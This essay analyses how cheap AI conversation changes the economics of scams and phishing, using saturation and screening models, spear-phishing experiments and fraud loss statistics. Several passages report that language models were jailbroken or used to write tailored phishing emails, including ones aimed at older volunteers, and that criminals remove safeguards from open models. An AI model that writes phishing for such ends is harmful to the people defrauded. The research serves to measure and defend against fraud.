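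In phishing, the stock is the pool of money that people could be tricked out of. Left alone, the pool grows quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears its natural limit. Each dollar stolen shrinks the pool by a dollar, or perhaps more, because the victim becomes more careful with whatever is left. Over the long run, phishers can take only as much as the pool replaces. When there is little phishing, total takings are small because few people draw on the pool, even though it is large. Takings rise with effort up to a peak, then decline, because constant phishing leaves almost nothing to take. Newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns only what other work would pay.

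Suppose someone then invents a cheaper way to phish. The first to use it earn good money for a while, but others copy them, effort rises, and the average return sinks to the new, lower cost. If effort was already past the level at which total takings peak, victims lose less in total. Herley and Florêncio therefore read a rise in phishing emails as a sign that phishers are doing badly, much as trawlers stay at sea longer when fish are scarce. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reports Herley's view that phishing pays like other low-skill jobs.

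The argument depends on phishing having passed its peak. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that when phishers work a total of E hours, the average hour brings in $(100 − E). They add hours until the average hour just covers its cost.

| Cost of an hour | Hours worked | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10 | $900 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| $10 | 90 | $900 |
| $2 | 98 | $196 |

As the cost of an hour falls from $90, the total stolen first rises and then falls. At $10, effort is nine times what it was at $90, but losses are the same. The b in the earlier formula isn't constant here. It rises from about 0.1 when an hour costs $90 to 1 at $50 and 9 at $10.

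Herley and Florêncio rejected the objection that phishing might still be on the rising side. They argued that newcomers would keep arriving until the peak was past, unless something kept them out or phishing at the peak would lose money. They took the second exception to mean that phishing could never pay at all, which is too strong. At $90 an hour in the table, ten hours of phishing pays even though fifty hours would lose money. Their other evidence is better. A survey had found that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails, so no large group remained that phishers had not tried.

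That is convincing for mass email, but much less so for scams that need a long conversation. Human labour kept those expensive, and few people have ever been targeted by a scammer who spent weeks talking to them. These scams may well be on the rising side of the curve, where cheaper conversation increases total losses, at least at first.

Herley and Florêncio also tried to check the theory against actual losses. Two independent measurements suggested that about 0.37% of web users typed a password into a phishing site in a year. Herley and Florêncio assumed that half of them lost money and each lost $200, the median in a survey by the research firm Gartner. Across 165 million American users, that came to $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of Gartner's own estimate. They were right to criticize the surveys. In one US government survey, a single doubtful report of a $485,000 loss would have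 raised the national total from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. But the median is the wrong figure for estimating a total, because a few very large losses barely affect it. With Gartner's mean of $886, the same method gives about $270 million, still far below Gartner's estimate. Herley and Florêncio said their own estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

They also expected phishing losses to keep falling as technology made the work easier. But Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa writes that the extent and cost of cybercrime as a whole have grown substantially in recent years. One reason he gives is that banks have avoided liability for many kinds of fraud, which has nothing to do with the cost of an attempt. In a case study using complaints to the FBI, crimes for which financial institutions are not liable caused far larger losses than crimes for which they are. This doesn't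 refute saturation, because losses can grow for years in a crowded market if A keeps rising. In the formula, A depends on how well somebody guards the target, and a bank that won't have to pay has less reason to guard it.

Saturation can happen quickly. Herley and Florêncio cite the English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships from 1625, whose unusually high profits disappeared within four years. The Klondike gold rush was over about two years after the news reached Seattle. If fraud behaves the same way, a cheaper technique could cause a burst of losses that subsides as competitors enter and the public grows wary, and figures from the first year or two would exaggerate its lasting effect.

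### What 350 million spam emails sold

Email was the first medium in which contacting a stranger cost next to nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the conversion rate of spam email. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected home computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed the operators' orders and changed the links in the emails, so that anyone who clicked on an advertisement for an online pharmacy landed on a harmless copy of its website. The copy broke down at the checkout, and the team counted everyone who got that far as a sale.

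Over 26 days, Storm's machines sent almost 350 million of these emails, and mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the website and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails sent. The average order was close to $100, and sales totaled $2,731.88.

According to press reports, sending spam cost a little under $80 per million emails, so the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 at the market rate. The pharmacy's marketers probably kept about half of the takings, or $1,370. At those prices the break-even rate was about one sale in 610,000 emails, and the actual rate was 20 times lower. Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, in which case their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. On the risky assumption that their sample was typical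 of the whole network, they estimated its revenue from pharmacy spam at about $3.5 million a year.

This fits the saturation model well in one respect. Attempts were almost free, spammers made an enormous number of them, the conversion rate was tiny, and only those with the lowest costs made a profit. But a single measurement gives only one point on the curve, and b can't be estimated without the slope. Spammers sent more of these emails to the United States than to any other country, and Americans had the lowest response rate, which may mean that heavy targeting makes people less likely to respond. Kanich and colleagues thought such differences between countries were more likely due to better filters and better-informed users.

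The study does show one way that sending more messages can get the sender blocked. Of the infected computers that reported their deliveries, 81% appeared on a blacklist that mail providers used to reject spam. Those not already listed were typically added within an hour and a half of receiving their orders. A chatbot that writes to ten thousand strangers a week might end up on such a list, which would be unlikely for a person who writes to ten.

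Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to use their conversion rate in any other setting. That warning applies here because most of the 28 customers wanted a product, the emails were crude, and nobody answered readers who wrote back. A chatbot can reply, and its conversion rate could be thousands of times higher and still follow the same downward path as competing chatbots multiply.

### Bottlenecks

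The saturation formula assumes that fraudsters can add attempts as fast as they like, but real businesses can't expand that freely. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercriminals to entrepreneurs and describes the stages of a new crime. The crime needs conditions that make it possible, and its founders must overcome a barrier to entry. They then look for a way to scale up and run into bottlenecks. If defenders are absent or ineffective, the crime can grow until saturation limits it.

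The team wrote on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that these criminals run "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They can't raise money from investors, so they pay for growth out of profits, which slows the move towards saturation. AI relaxes this limit because a fraudster can rent a model by the conversation without first hiring and housing a workforce.

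AI does not remove the bottleneck in cashing out. In the extreme case, if the mule accounts available to the furniture scam can handle at most 28,600 payments a year, cheaper chat cannot increase the number of victims whose money reaches the fraudsters. Fraudsters bid against each other for the accounts, and the launderers' fee rises until an attempt only breaks even. With a conversion rate of 2.9% and a cost of 2 cents per conversation, fraudsters break even when they keep 70 cents of each $70. The launderers would take the other 99%, including the whole saving from AI.

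In practice, rising fees would attract new launderers long before the fees reached 99%, so the number of victims would rise somewhat. But the example shows that when one stage of a crime becomes cheap and the next does not, the money goes to the people who run the next stage. Launderers in China have charged a 60% fee since the crackdown there, which suggests that they can charge a lot when cash-out is scarce.

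### BCG's forecast

The Boston Consulting Group's *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* (Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues, June 2026) forecasts that once AI systems can run scams from start to finish, the cost of committing fraud could fall by 90% or more and successful fraud could at least double.

The two figures, a tenfold fall in cost and a twofold rise in successful fraud, imply an elasticity of 0.30 (log 2 divided by log 10), meaning that successful fraud rises by about 0.3% for each 1% fall in cost. In the saturation model, the elasticity is 1/b − 1, so the forecast corresponds to a b of about 0.77. Attempts would rise twentyfold and the conversion rate would fall to a tenth of its current level. By this reckoning, BCG's forecast is fairly cautious. The same fall in cost would produce ten times as many victims if b were 0.5, and no more than now if b were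 1.

The article doesn't explain where either number comes from. It says that the abilities of AI agents have improved tenfold a year since 2024, and that open models, whose safeguards criminals can remove, catch up with the leading ones within six to twelve months. These trends help predict when software will be able to run a long scam, but they don't show what it would cost or how many people would fall for it.

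A 90% fall in cost is plausible for some scams. Wesselink and colleagues imagine AI agents that not only talk to victims but also search social media for likely targets, build fake profiles and vary their payment requests to find out which ones pass a bank's checks. If software takes over all of these jobs, AI can cut more of the budget than the part spent on conversation. But the scenario leaves out the money launderers, and a 90% fall looks unachievable for an investment scam that pays marketers $1,000 for each new depositor. If the total cost fell by half instead, an elasticity of 0.3 would mean about 23% more successful fraud.

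Nothing in the article supports the doubling in particular. The forecast is also unclear about whether the number of successful scams would double or the money lost to them, and these could differ widely if most of the new scams are small. Because both figures come with "or more", the forecast would be hard to prove wrong unless fraud stayed roughly flat. BCG sells advice to banks, and the article recommends five things for banks to do, so BCG has a reason to make the threat look urgent. Doubling is a reasonable guess for scams that consist mostly of talk, but there is no evidence for it for fraud as a whole.

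### New offenders

Wesselink and colleagues also expect AI to draw in thousands of new scammers, because one person or a small team could do what used to take an organisation. It is easy to count these newcomers' attempts twice, because the saturation model already has attempts rising until they are no longer profitable, whether existing gangs or beginners make them. If the market is already crowded, a newcomer with the same costs mostly takes victims from other scammers.

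Newcomers add victims when something other than cost was limiting attempts. Suppose that few people had the language skills or contacts to run a certain scam, and that this kept attempts at a tenth of the break-even level. With b at 0.8, the conversion rate would be 6.3 times the break-even rate, and the few people running the scam would be making high profits. If AI removed the barrier without making attempts cheaper, attempts would rise tenfold, the number of victims would rise by 58%, and the high profits would disappear. If attempts also became cheaper, the number of victims would rise further.

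A newcomer may also be willing to work for less. Herley and Florêncio noted that phishers from places where other work pays badly drive out those with better alternatives. AI makes this more likely in scams that used to require fluent English, because a worker in a poor country can now write fluently to a victim in a rich one.

Evidence that AI is bringing in new offenders is thin. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found that generative AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. People with few skills got little out of AI coding tools because they already had ready-made scripts, and beginners valued the forums' company and status as much as the technical knowledge. AI had made the most difference in work that was already highly automated, such as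 manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. This looks more like existing operators increasing their output than new people arriving, and the study also found signs that saturation was limiting growth.

These forums are mainly for people who deal in hacking tools and services, and the study left out organised crime groups. Someone kept out of romance scams only by poor English would not need a hacking forum, so the data would probably miss them. Beginners may also keep arriving when there is little real opportunity. Herley and Florêncio observed that stories of easy money attract people to phishing long after the returns have gone, and that experienced phishers can earn more by selling tools and services to these beginners than by phishing. In their model, the beginners lose money as a group and reduce everyone else's takings by crowding the market.

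## Who is targeted when persuasion is cheap?

The saturation model assumes that everyone is equally likely to pay, but some people are much better prospects than others. A fraudster who pays for every conversation tries to avoid poor prospects. When conversations are cheap, fraudsters have less reason to be selective, which should change whom they contact as well as how many people they contact.

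### Why scam emails mention Nigeria

In an advance-fee scam, the fraudster promises a large sum and asks for a smaller payment first. The best-known version is the email about a fortune stuck in West Africa. Although this story has become a joke and scammers could just as easily name any other country, 51% of the emails in one online catalogue of these scams mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

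*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why scammers send emails that most people find ridiculous. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering the people who reply takes a lot of work. The scammer wastes the most work on people who write back and forth for weeks and then back out. A ridiculous story puts these people off at the start, so the few who still reply are unusually likely to send money. A more believable email would bring in more replies and more payers, but the scammer would lose more on the people who didn't pay than the extra payers were worth.

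Herley argued this from a model and did not test it by comparing the takings from different versions of the email. Scammers may simply copy emails that seem to work for others. But the model gives a definite prediction of what happens when answering replies becomes cheap.

### The screening rule

Suppose a scammer could approach N people, and a share d of them would pay if the scammer worked on them. G is the net gain from someone who pays, and C is the cost of working on someone who doesn't. (In the earlier formula, G is kV − c − R and C is c + R.) The scammer can't tell in advance who will pay, but uses clues, such as where people live or whether they answered a silly email, to rank everyone from most to least promising. The scammer then works down the list to some cut-off.

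Let tp, the true-positive rate, be the share of all the potential payers who are above the cut-off. Let fp, the false-positive rate, be the share of all the non-payers who are above it. The profit is then

N × [d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C]

Moving the cut-off down a little adds some payers, worth d × G times the rise in tp, and some non-payers, who cost (1 − d) × C times the rise in fp. The scammer should keep going until the two are equal, which happens when

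(rise in tp) / (rise in fp) = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

The left side is the slope of the curve of tp against fp. The curve is steep at the top of the list, where payers are concentrated, and flattens further down. When the right side is large, the fraudster therefore stops early.

If d = 0.001 and G = $1,000, the right side is 999 × 0.01, or about 10, when a wasted conversation costs $10, and about 0.1 when it costs 10 cents. The scammer keeps pursuing people until the next person's chance of paying falls to C/G, which is one in 100 in the first case and one in 10,000 in the second.

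How many people that adds depends on how good the ranking is. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can compare a random payer with a random non-payer and rank the payer higher 90% of the time. Applied to a million people, that curve gives:

| | Wasted conversation costs $10 | Wasted conversation costs $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the cut-off | 10 | 0.1 |
| Payers found, out of 1,000 | 358 | 985 |
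| Non-payers worked on | 14,800 | 642,000 |
| Profit | $210,000 | $921,000 |
| Profit from working on everyone | −$9.0 million | $900,000 |

The scammer targets more than 40 times as many people but gets less than three times as many to pay. The share who pay falls from 2.4% to 0.15%, but the scammer earns over four times as much.

When a conversation costs $10, the scammer needs a story that screens out people unlikely to pay, because talking to all million people would lose $9 million. When it costs 10 cents, screening adds only about 2% to what the scammer would make by talking to everyone. A story that drives people away then loses potential payers for little gain, so scam stories should become more believable. Smaller sums also become worth taking. If one person in 1,000 pays, talking to everyone breaks even at a gain of $9,990 per payer when a wasted conversation costs $10, and at $99.90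 when it costs 10 cents.

Herley also pointed out that a small operator has to be choosier than the rule suggests. Someone with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt, when one target in 1,000 pays, has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first payment. At 10 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 100,000 conversations and there is almost no risk of this. The lower cost should help beginners more than established gangs.

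The table describes one scammer facing a fixed public. If many scammers target more people at once, saturation lowers d, which raises the slope again. To bring the slope back to 10, d would have to fall a hundredfold, to one payer in 100,000.

A bigger limitation is that C covers everything the scammer does after a person replies, and software can't do all of that cheaply yet. In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, a senior specialist took over when it was time to ask for money. In scams like that, software will probably talk to everyone who replies and pass only the keenest to a person. The opening story can be believable because the screening happens in the chat.

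### Protection by being unusual

Scammers have trouble finding rare victims. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, supposes that one person in 10,000 would pay and that the scammer needs one success in every 20 attempts. The scammer then needs clues that are 500 times as common among people who would pay as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. A scammer who can profit from one success in 10,000 attempts needs no clues.

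People fall for different scams. One person would send a deposit for a puppy but never believe in a tax refund. In an example from Herley's 2012 paper, the gain from a payer is nine times the cost of a wasted attempt, and one person in 100 would fall for the same scam. The scammer's best strategy reaches 34% of these potential victims. When Herley divides them among 20 different scams, so that each scam works on only one person in 2,000, scammers reach about 2% of them. If attempts became 100 times cheaper, the curve used in the example would put that share at about 68%.

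Cheap AI conversation threatens people whose main protection was that the scams suited to them weren't worth running. Some evidence suggests that fraudsters can already run many types of scam at once. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 102,054 reports that Americans made to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker between February 2024 and October 2025 into 18 types of story, and linked reports that shared phone numbers, email addresses or websites. The largest cluster had 3,809 reports and included all 18 types. This cluster may not be the work of a single gang, because separate fraudsters could get the same phone numbers from a common supplier.

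### Reach or tailoring

Fraudsters can also raise their odds of success by tailoring their approach to each target. In 2010 this seemed profitable only against the richest targets. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of targets, from non-scalable ones, which take more work for each additional target.

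Herley assumed that Storm's 350 million spam emails cost about $2,800, the amount they brought in. At the minimum wage, the same money would pay for an hour's work on each of 386 people. In an experiment Herley cites, tailoring a phishing email raised the share of people who fell for it from 16% to 72%. But a success rate 4.5 times as high can't make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people.

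A fraudster who tailors attacks therefore has to take far more from each victim, which is possible only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and the fraudster can tell who they are. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. That seems too low, but the argument only needs wealth to be very unequal. Most people would then never meet a tailored attack, because their savings would not be worth the hour spent tailoring it. In the 2012 paper, Herley added that the fraudster also has to be able to get the money out, and a list of the world's richest people does not help with that.

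Does AI remove the trade-off? By Herley's definition it doesn't make tailoring scalable, because writing to twice as many people still doubles the computing bill. It does make the cost per person much lower. Researchers who did the job by hand in 2024 took about 34 minutes to look up one person and write an email, while software did it for about four cents. Here is what Storm's $2,800 would buy at each price, with the hand-written emails costed at the minimum wage:

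| Method | Cost per person | People reached | Share who must click to match Storm's 10,522 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spam | $0.000008 | 350 million | 0.003% |
| Tailored by AI | $0.04 | 70,000 | 15% |
| Tailored by hand | $4.11 | 680 | Impossible |

AI cuts the gap in reach from about 500,000 to one to 5,000 to one. A click rate of 15% is high, but it is no longer absurd. (The four cents covers only the research and writing, and the fraudster still has to get the emails past spam filters.)

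The trade-off remains for goods that earn almost nothing per message. Herley calculated that tailoring Storm's emails would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each, and four cents is 2,000 times that. Tailoring is profitable where a success is worth much more than a pharmacy order, as in most kinds of authorised fraud.

### Do people click on tailored emails?

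The four-cent figure comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

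| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI, corrected by a person | 56% |

The software searched the web for each person, then wrote a profile and the email. Its profiles were accurate and useful 88% of the time, and it profiled the wrong person 4% of the time.

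The 12% is a weak baseline because the team started with real spam and edited it until email programs stopped blocking it, so the comparison is partly between a clumsy email and a good one. The human experts' result is more informative. They wrote a single email offering research posts to students in any subject, and it did as well as the AI's individual ones, so tailoring to the person brought no visible gain over an email that suited the whole group. The team noted that one email would be unlikely to suit a larger and more varied audience.

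Each group was so small that one person changed its click rate by about four percentage points, and clicks are weak evidence of payments. The team's estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable therefore rests on little evidence about money. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

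*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a much larger field experiment that gives better evidence for the effect of tailoring itself. Researchers emailed about 7,700 people, using each address as a search query to collect personal information. The click rate for tailored emails was almost three times the rate for generic ones, whether a person or an AI had written the generic version. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute involved, gives a factor of 2.4 for clicks on links. The gain came from the personal information, since generic emails written by AI did no better than those written by people. It is smaller than the 4.5 times that Herley allowed for, but tailoring now costs cents.

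*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) had 180 American workers rate AI-written phishing emails that they knew were fake. The simplest emails named only the recipient's workplace. Further levels added the person's name and job title, then their duties, then a colleague and a shared project. Each level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the most detailed emails had about twice the odds of the simplest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that would normally arrive some other way. When emails had more personal detail, people who would not click were also less likely to report them and more likely to just delete them. That helps the fraudster, because unreported emails can't be used to improve filters.

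Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) were also less suspicious of more personal emails. Seven of the ten emails they suspected most were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten they suspected least. Like Francia's workers, they were rating emails, so neither study shows how people treat a message in a busy inbox.

### Older people

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, with each person getting one to three. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. Eight of the clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's models, and none came from the 73 written by DeepSeek and GPT.

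The test shows that cheap AI emails get some older people to click. One was a retired physician of 85 who had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, until the bank declined the payment. But the 11% isn't evidence that older people are easier to deceive or that AI deceives them better, because the test included no younger people and no human-written emails. It also can't be usefully compared with the 54% in the earlier experiment, where the emails, the recruitment and the people were all different. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which probably made them more careful.

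Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses to the FBI for 2024, so older people with savings were probably among fraudsters' top targets before AI. If so, the screening rule predicts that more fraudsters will contact them, but most newly targeted people will be younger or poorer. The number of older victims could rise while their share of all victims falls.

### Modest savings, smaller languages and small firms

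The clearest prediction is that scammers will target more people with modest savings, who become worth targeting when a conversation costs cents instead of an hour's wages. Ma and colleagues found that some types of scam aim to reach as many people as possible, others to convert a high share of them, and others to take large sums. Cheap conversation should favour the first type, but their data can't confirm this because the reports don't reliably show which scams used AI. Squire's $70 delivery-fee scam shows that costs are low enough for small scams, but it involved no real buyer.

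Speakers of smaller languages had a different protection, because a gang had to find and pay someone fluent, and a small population might not repay the expense. AI removes most of that cost. Heiding and Lermen argue that language barriers no longer hold fraudsters back, but they tested only English. The scam workers Gressel's team interviewed were translating into Arabic, Spanish and Cantonese, which all have tens of millions of speakers. The argument is sound for languages like Estonian or Icelandic, but there is no evidence for it yet.

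These populations may also be less practised at spotting scams. Kanich and colleagues thought Americans responded so little to Storm's spam probably because they had better filters and were better informed. If people learn to spot scams partly by seeing them, those who have seen few in their own language would respond more often at first.

The barrier to targeting small firms was research. Finding out who approves invoices at a company with 15 staff takes about as long as at a large one and leads to a smaller payment. Software that does the research for four cents makes small firms worth targeting, and Francia's results suggest that a colleague's name and a current project are useful details to find. But the study compared levels of detail, not sizes of firm, so the conclusion about small firms is also an inference.

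### Fake executives

Fraudsters who imitate an executive target employees who can make transfers. Herley expected this kind of attack to survive competition from mass fraud, because the money is concentrated and easy to locate.

The video call that cost Arup about US$25 million is the best evidence that impersonating colleagues on video works. In Ashraf's reconstruction, the employee received an email, then joined a conference with several fake colleagues, then received instructions by private message. There is no record that the employee checked through another channel. Ashraf argues that the fraudsters left no comfortable moment to do so, because breaking off a confidential meeting to verify the finance chief's identity would have looked unprofessional.

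A single case can't show how often such calls fail, or whether they are becoming more common. As fakes get cheaper, the rule predicts that fraudsters will try them on companies with much less money to lose than Arup.

### Paying for proof of a person

When a fluent, friendly and well-informed message costs a few cents, people can infer very little from it about who sent it. Buyers who realise this will look for something that is expensive to fake, like the guarded buyer in Squire's experiment, who wanted a person it could find again. Some may pay extra for a shop with an address, a bank with a branch or an adviser they can meet.

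The screening rule shows why this could work. If a buyer insists on proof that costs a fraudster $10 to fake, the slope for such buyers in the earlier example returns to about 10, and most of them are no longer worth targeting. The proof must be expensive to fake. The phone numbers that some of Squire's sellers invented cost nothing, and the buyer had no way to call them. Ashraf expects that as more companies call back to verify requests, fraudsters will arrange to answer those calls with cloned voices.

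The protection would also be uneven, because fraudsters who give up on buyers who demand proof can still target everyone else. Someone looking for free furniture, for example, is unlikely to pay more to buy from a seller with a showroom. People with modest savings could be worse off in two ways, because they become worth targeting just as safety starts to cost extra.

Honest sellers may lose too. Ashraf cites findings from the US standards agency NIST that people trust genuine content less when its label of origin is incomplete than when it has no label. A small trader with a new account and no reviews already looks much like a scammer. None of these studies measured what buyers would pay for human contact, so it is unknown how far they will go to avoid such traders.

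## What do the figures show so far?

If AI has made persuasion much cheaper, the fraud statistics for 2025 may already show it. Losses have gone up, but it is harder to tell whether AI is the reason, because losses were rising quickly before ChatGPT existed and most statistics don't record how the fraudster worked.

### Total losses

The FBI collects complaints from the public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts losses in 2025 at $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024, across 1,008,597 complaints. Fraud accounted for about 85% of those losses, and the rest came from other crimes, such as data breaches and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay).

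The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, keeps its own database. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, gives total losses of $15.9 billion for 2025 from 3 million reports, up from 2.6 million reports in 2024. Adding this total to the FBI's would count some losses twice, because the FBI's centre passes reports to the FTC.

| Year | FBI losses | Change in a year | FTC losses |
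|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | about $3 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | over $6 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $15.9 billion |

The FBI's total shows no clear break, in percentage or dollar terms, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It grew by a larger percentage in each of the two years up to then than in any year since. The last two increases are the largest in dollars, at more than $4 billion each.

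The best-known forecast of AI's effect on fraud came from the consulting firm Deloitte in 2024. It projected that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, growth of about 32% a year. Deloitte's starting figure is much closer to the FBI's total for 2023 than to the FTC's, so the FBI's figures are the better check on the forecast. Growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI reported $20.9 billion. To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027. At the 2025 rate, they would reach about $33 billion.

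So the forecast is slightly behind. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the FBI's total had already grown by an average of 44% a year from 2020 to 2023. Extending that trend with some slowing would have given much the same number without considering AI. The forecast also starts from roughly everything that people reported losing to internet crime in 2023, so the $40 billion is not an estimate of what AI fraud will cost.

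### Who lost money, and to what

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Average losses rise with age, much as savings do. People aged 60 and over lost 59% more than in 2024, and their share of all losses rose from about 29% to 37%. Their share of investment fraud complaints also rose, from 20% to 23%. Under the screening rule, fraud should have shifted towards younger and poorer targets instead.

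Part of the rise among older people may come from how the FBI receives or sorts complaints. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by about a third. Fraudsters are unlikely to have changed their targets that abruptly.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change in losses | Change in complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
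|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | +32% | +52% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | +10% | +16% | 0.5% |
| Tech or customer support | $2.13 billion | +46% | +33% | 1.2% |
| Romance and false friendship | $0.93 billion | +38% | +29% | 2.7% |
| Posing as government officials | $0.80 billion | +97% | +87% | 0.8% |
| Goods not paid for or not delivered | $0.50 billion | −36% | +14% | 1.1% |

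Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to transfer money, grew fairly slowly. This category includes fake executives on video calls. Frauds that depend on talking to one person for a long time, such as investment and romance scams, grew faster, as would be expected if AI made conversation cheaper.

The last row is the nearest match to Squire's $70 furniture scam, but its average loss is about $8,900. People who lose $70 evidently rarely report it to the FBI, so complaint data are a poor measure of the small scams that AI should help most.

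### Britain

British banks report fraud directly to their trade body, UK Finance, so its figures don't depend on victims reporting to a government agency. UK Finance counted 4.06 million cases in 2025, up 11%, and losses of £1.28 billion, up 4%, so the average loss per case fell by about 6%. Losses from authorised fraud, which depends entirely on persuading the victim to make the payment, rose by 19%, while unauthorised losses fell by 5%. That split fits the idea that AI mostly helps with persuasion.

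In Britain, losses to purchase, investment and romance scams were the highest since comparable records began in 2020. Losses to impersonation, fake invoices and fake chief executives were the lowest, even though cloned voices and faces ought to help impersonators more than anyone. In the United States, losses to people posing as officials nearly doubled in the same year. Fraudsters could use the same software in both countries, so the difference must come from something else, such as better checks at British banks or the rules that make those banks refund most victims.

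BioCatch, the fraud-detection company, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 across nine British financial institutions. If attempts rose by 62% and authorised losses by 19%, b in the saturation model would be about 0.64, low enough for extra attempts to add to losses. This estimate is very rough, because better detection can raise the number of attempts recorded and the nine institutions aren't the whole market.

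### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began to record whether a complaint involved AI. It found 22,364 that did (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). One year of data is not enough to show a trend.

Complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the gap is because investment fraud, which has very large losses, makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI and only 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was $145,000 where the victim mentioned AI and $118,500 overall.

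The count probably misses some cases, because victims often can't tell a chatbot's message from a person's, or a deepfake from real footage. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints. Fraudsters may use AI less against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

According to the FBI, victims linked AI to $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the figures don't show this, because the gap would be the same if most of these scams had used no AI.

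The count can also be too high, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about a fake fund that promised to trade with AI would count, even if a person had typed every message. The FTC reports that deceptive claims about AI products have become more common, and it has sued companies for exaggerating how much customers could earn with their AI. Even where the fraudster did use a chatbot, the victim might have paid without it.

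A little algebra shows how wide the uncertainty is. Let a be the true share of complaints in which the fraudster used AI, m the share of those victims who mention it, and f the share of other victims who mention AI for some other reason. Then

share that mentions AI = am + (1 − a)f

The FBI's 2.2% figure can't settle how common AI fraud is, because it is compatible with both high and low rates. If one in 20 victims of AI fraud notices the AI and nobody else mentions it, fraudsters must have used AI in 44% of cases to produce that figure. If half of them notice, but 2% of the other victims mention AI because of a sales pitch, the true share is below 0.5%.

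### Do scams that buy AI earn more?

A widely repeated claim is that AI scams are 4.5 times as profitable as others. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026) attributes it to a blog post by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its data to governments and businesses. The calculation appears in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), which the company's head of cyber threat intelligence gave to a US Senate committee. The testimony compares scam operations that had made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese AI vendors with operations that had not. Those with such payments took an average of $3.2 million each, and those without took $719,000.

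These are takings, from which nobody has subtracted wages, software or launderers' fees, so the figure has nothing to do with profit.

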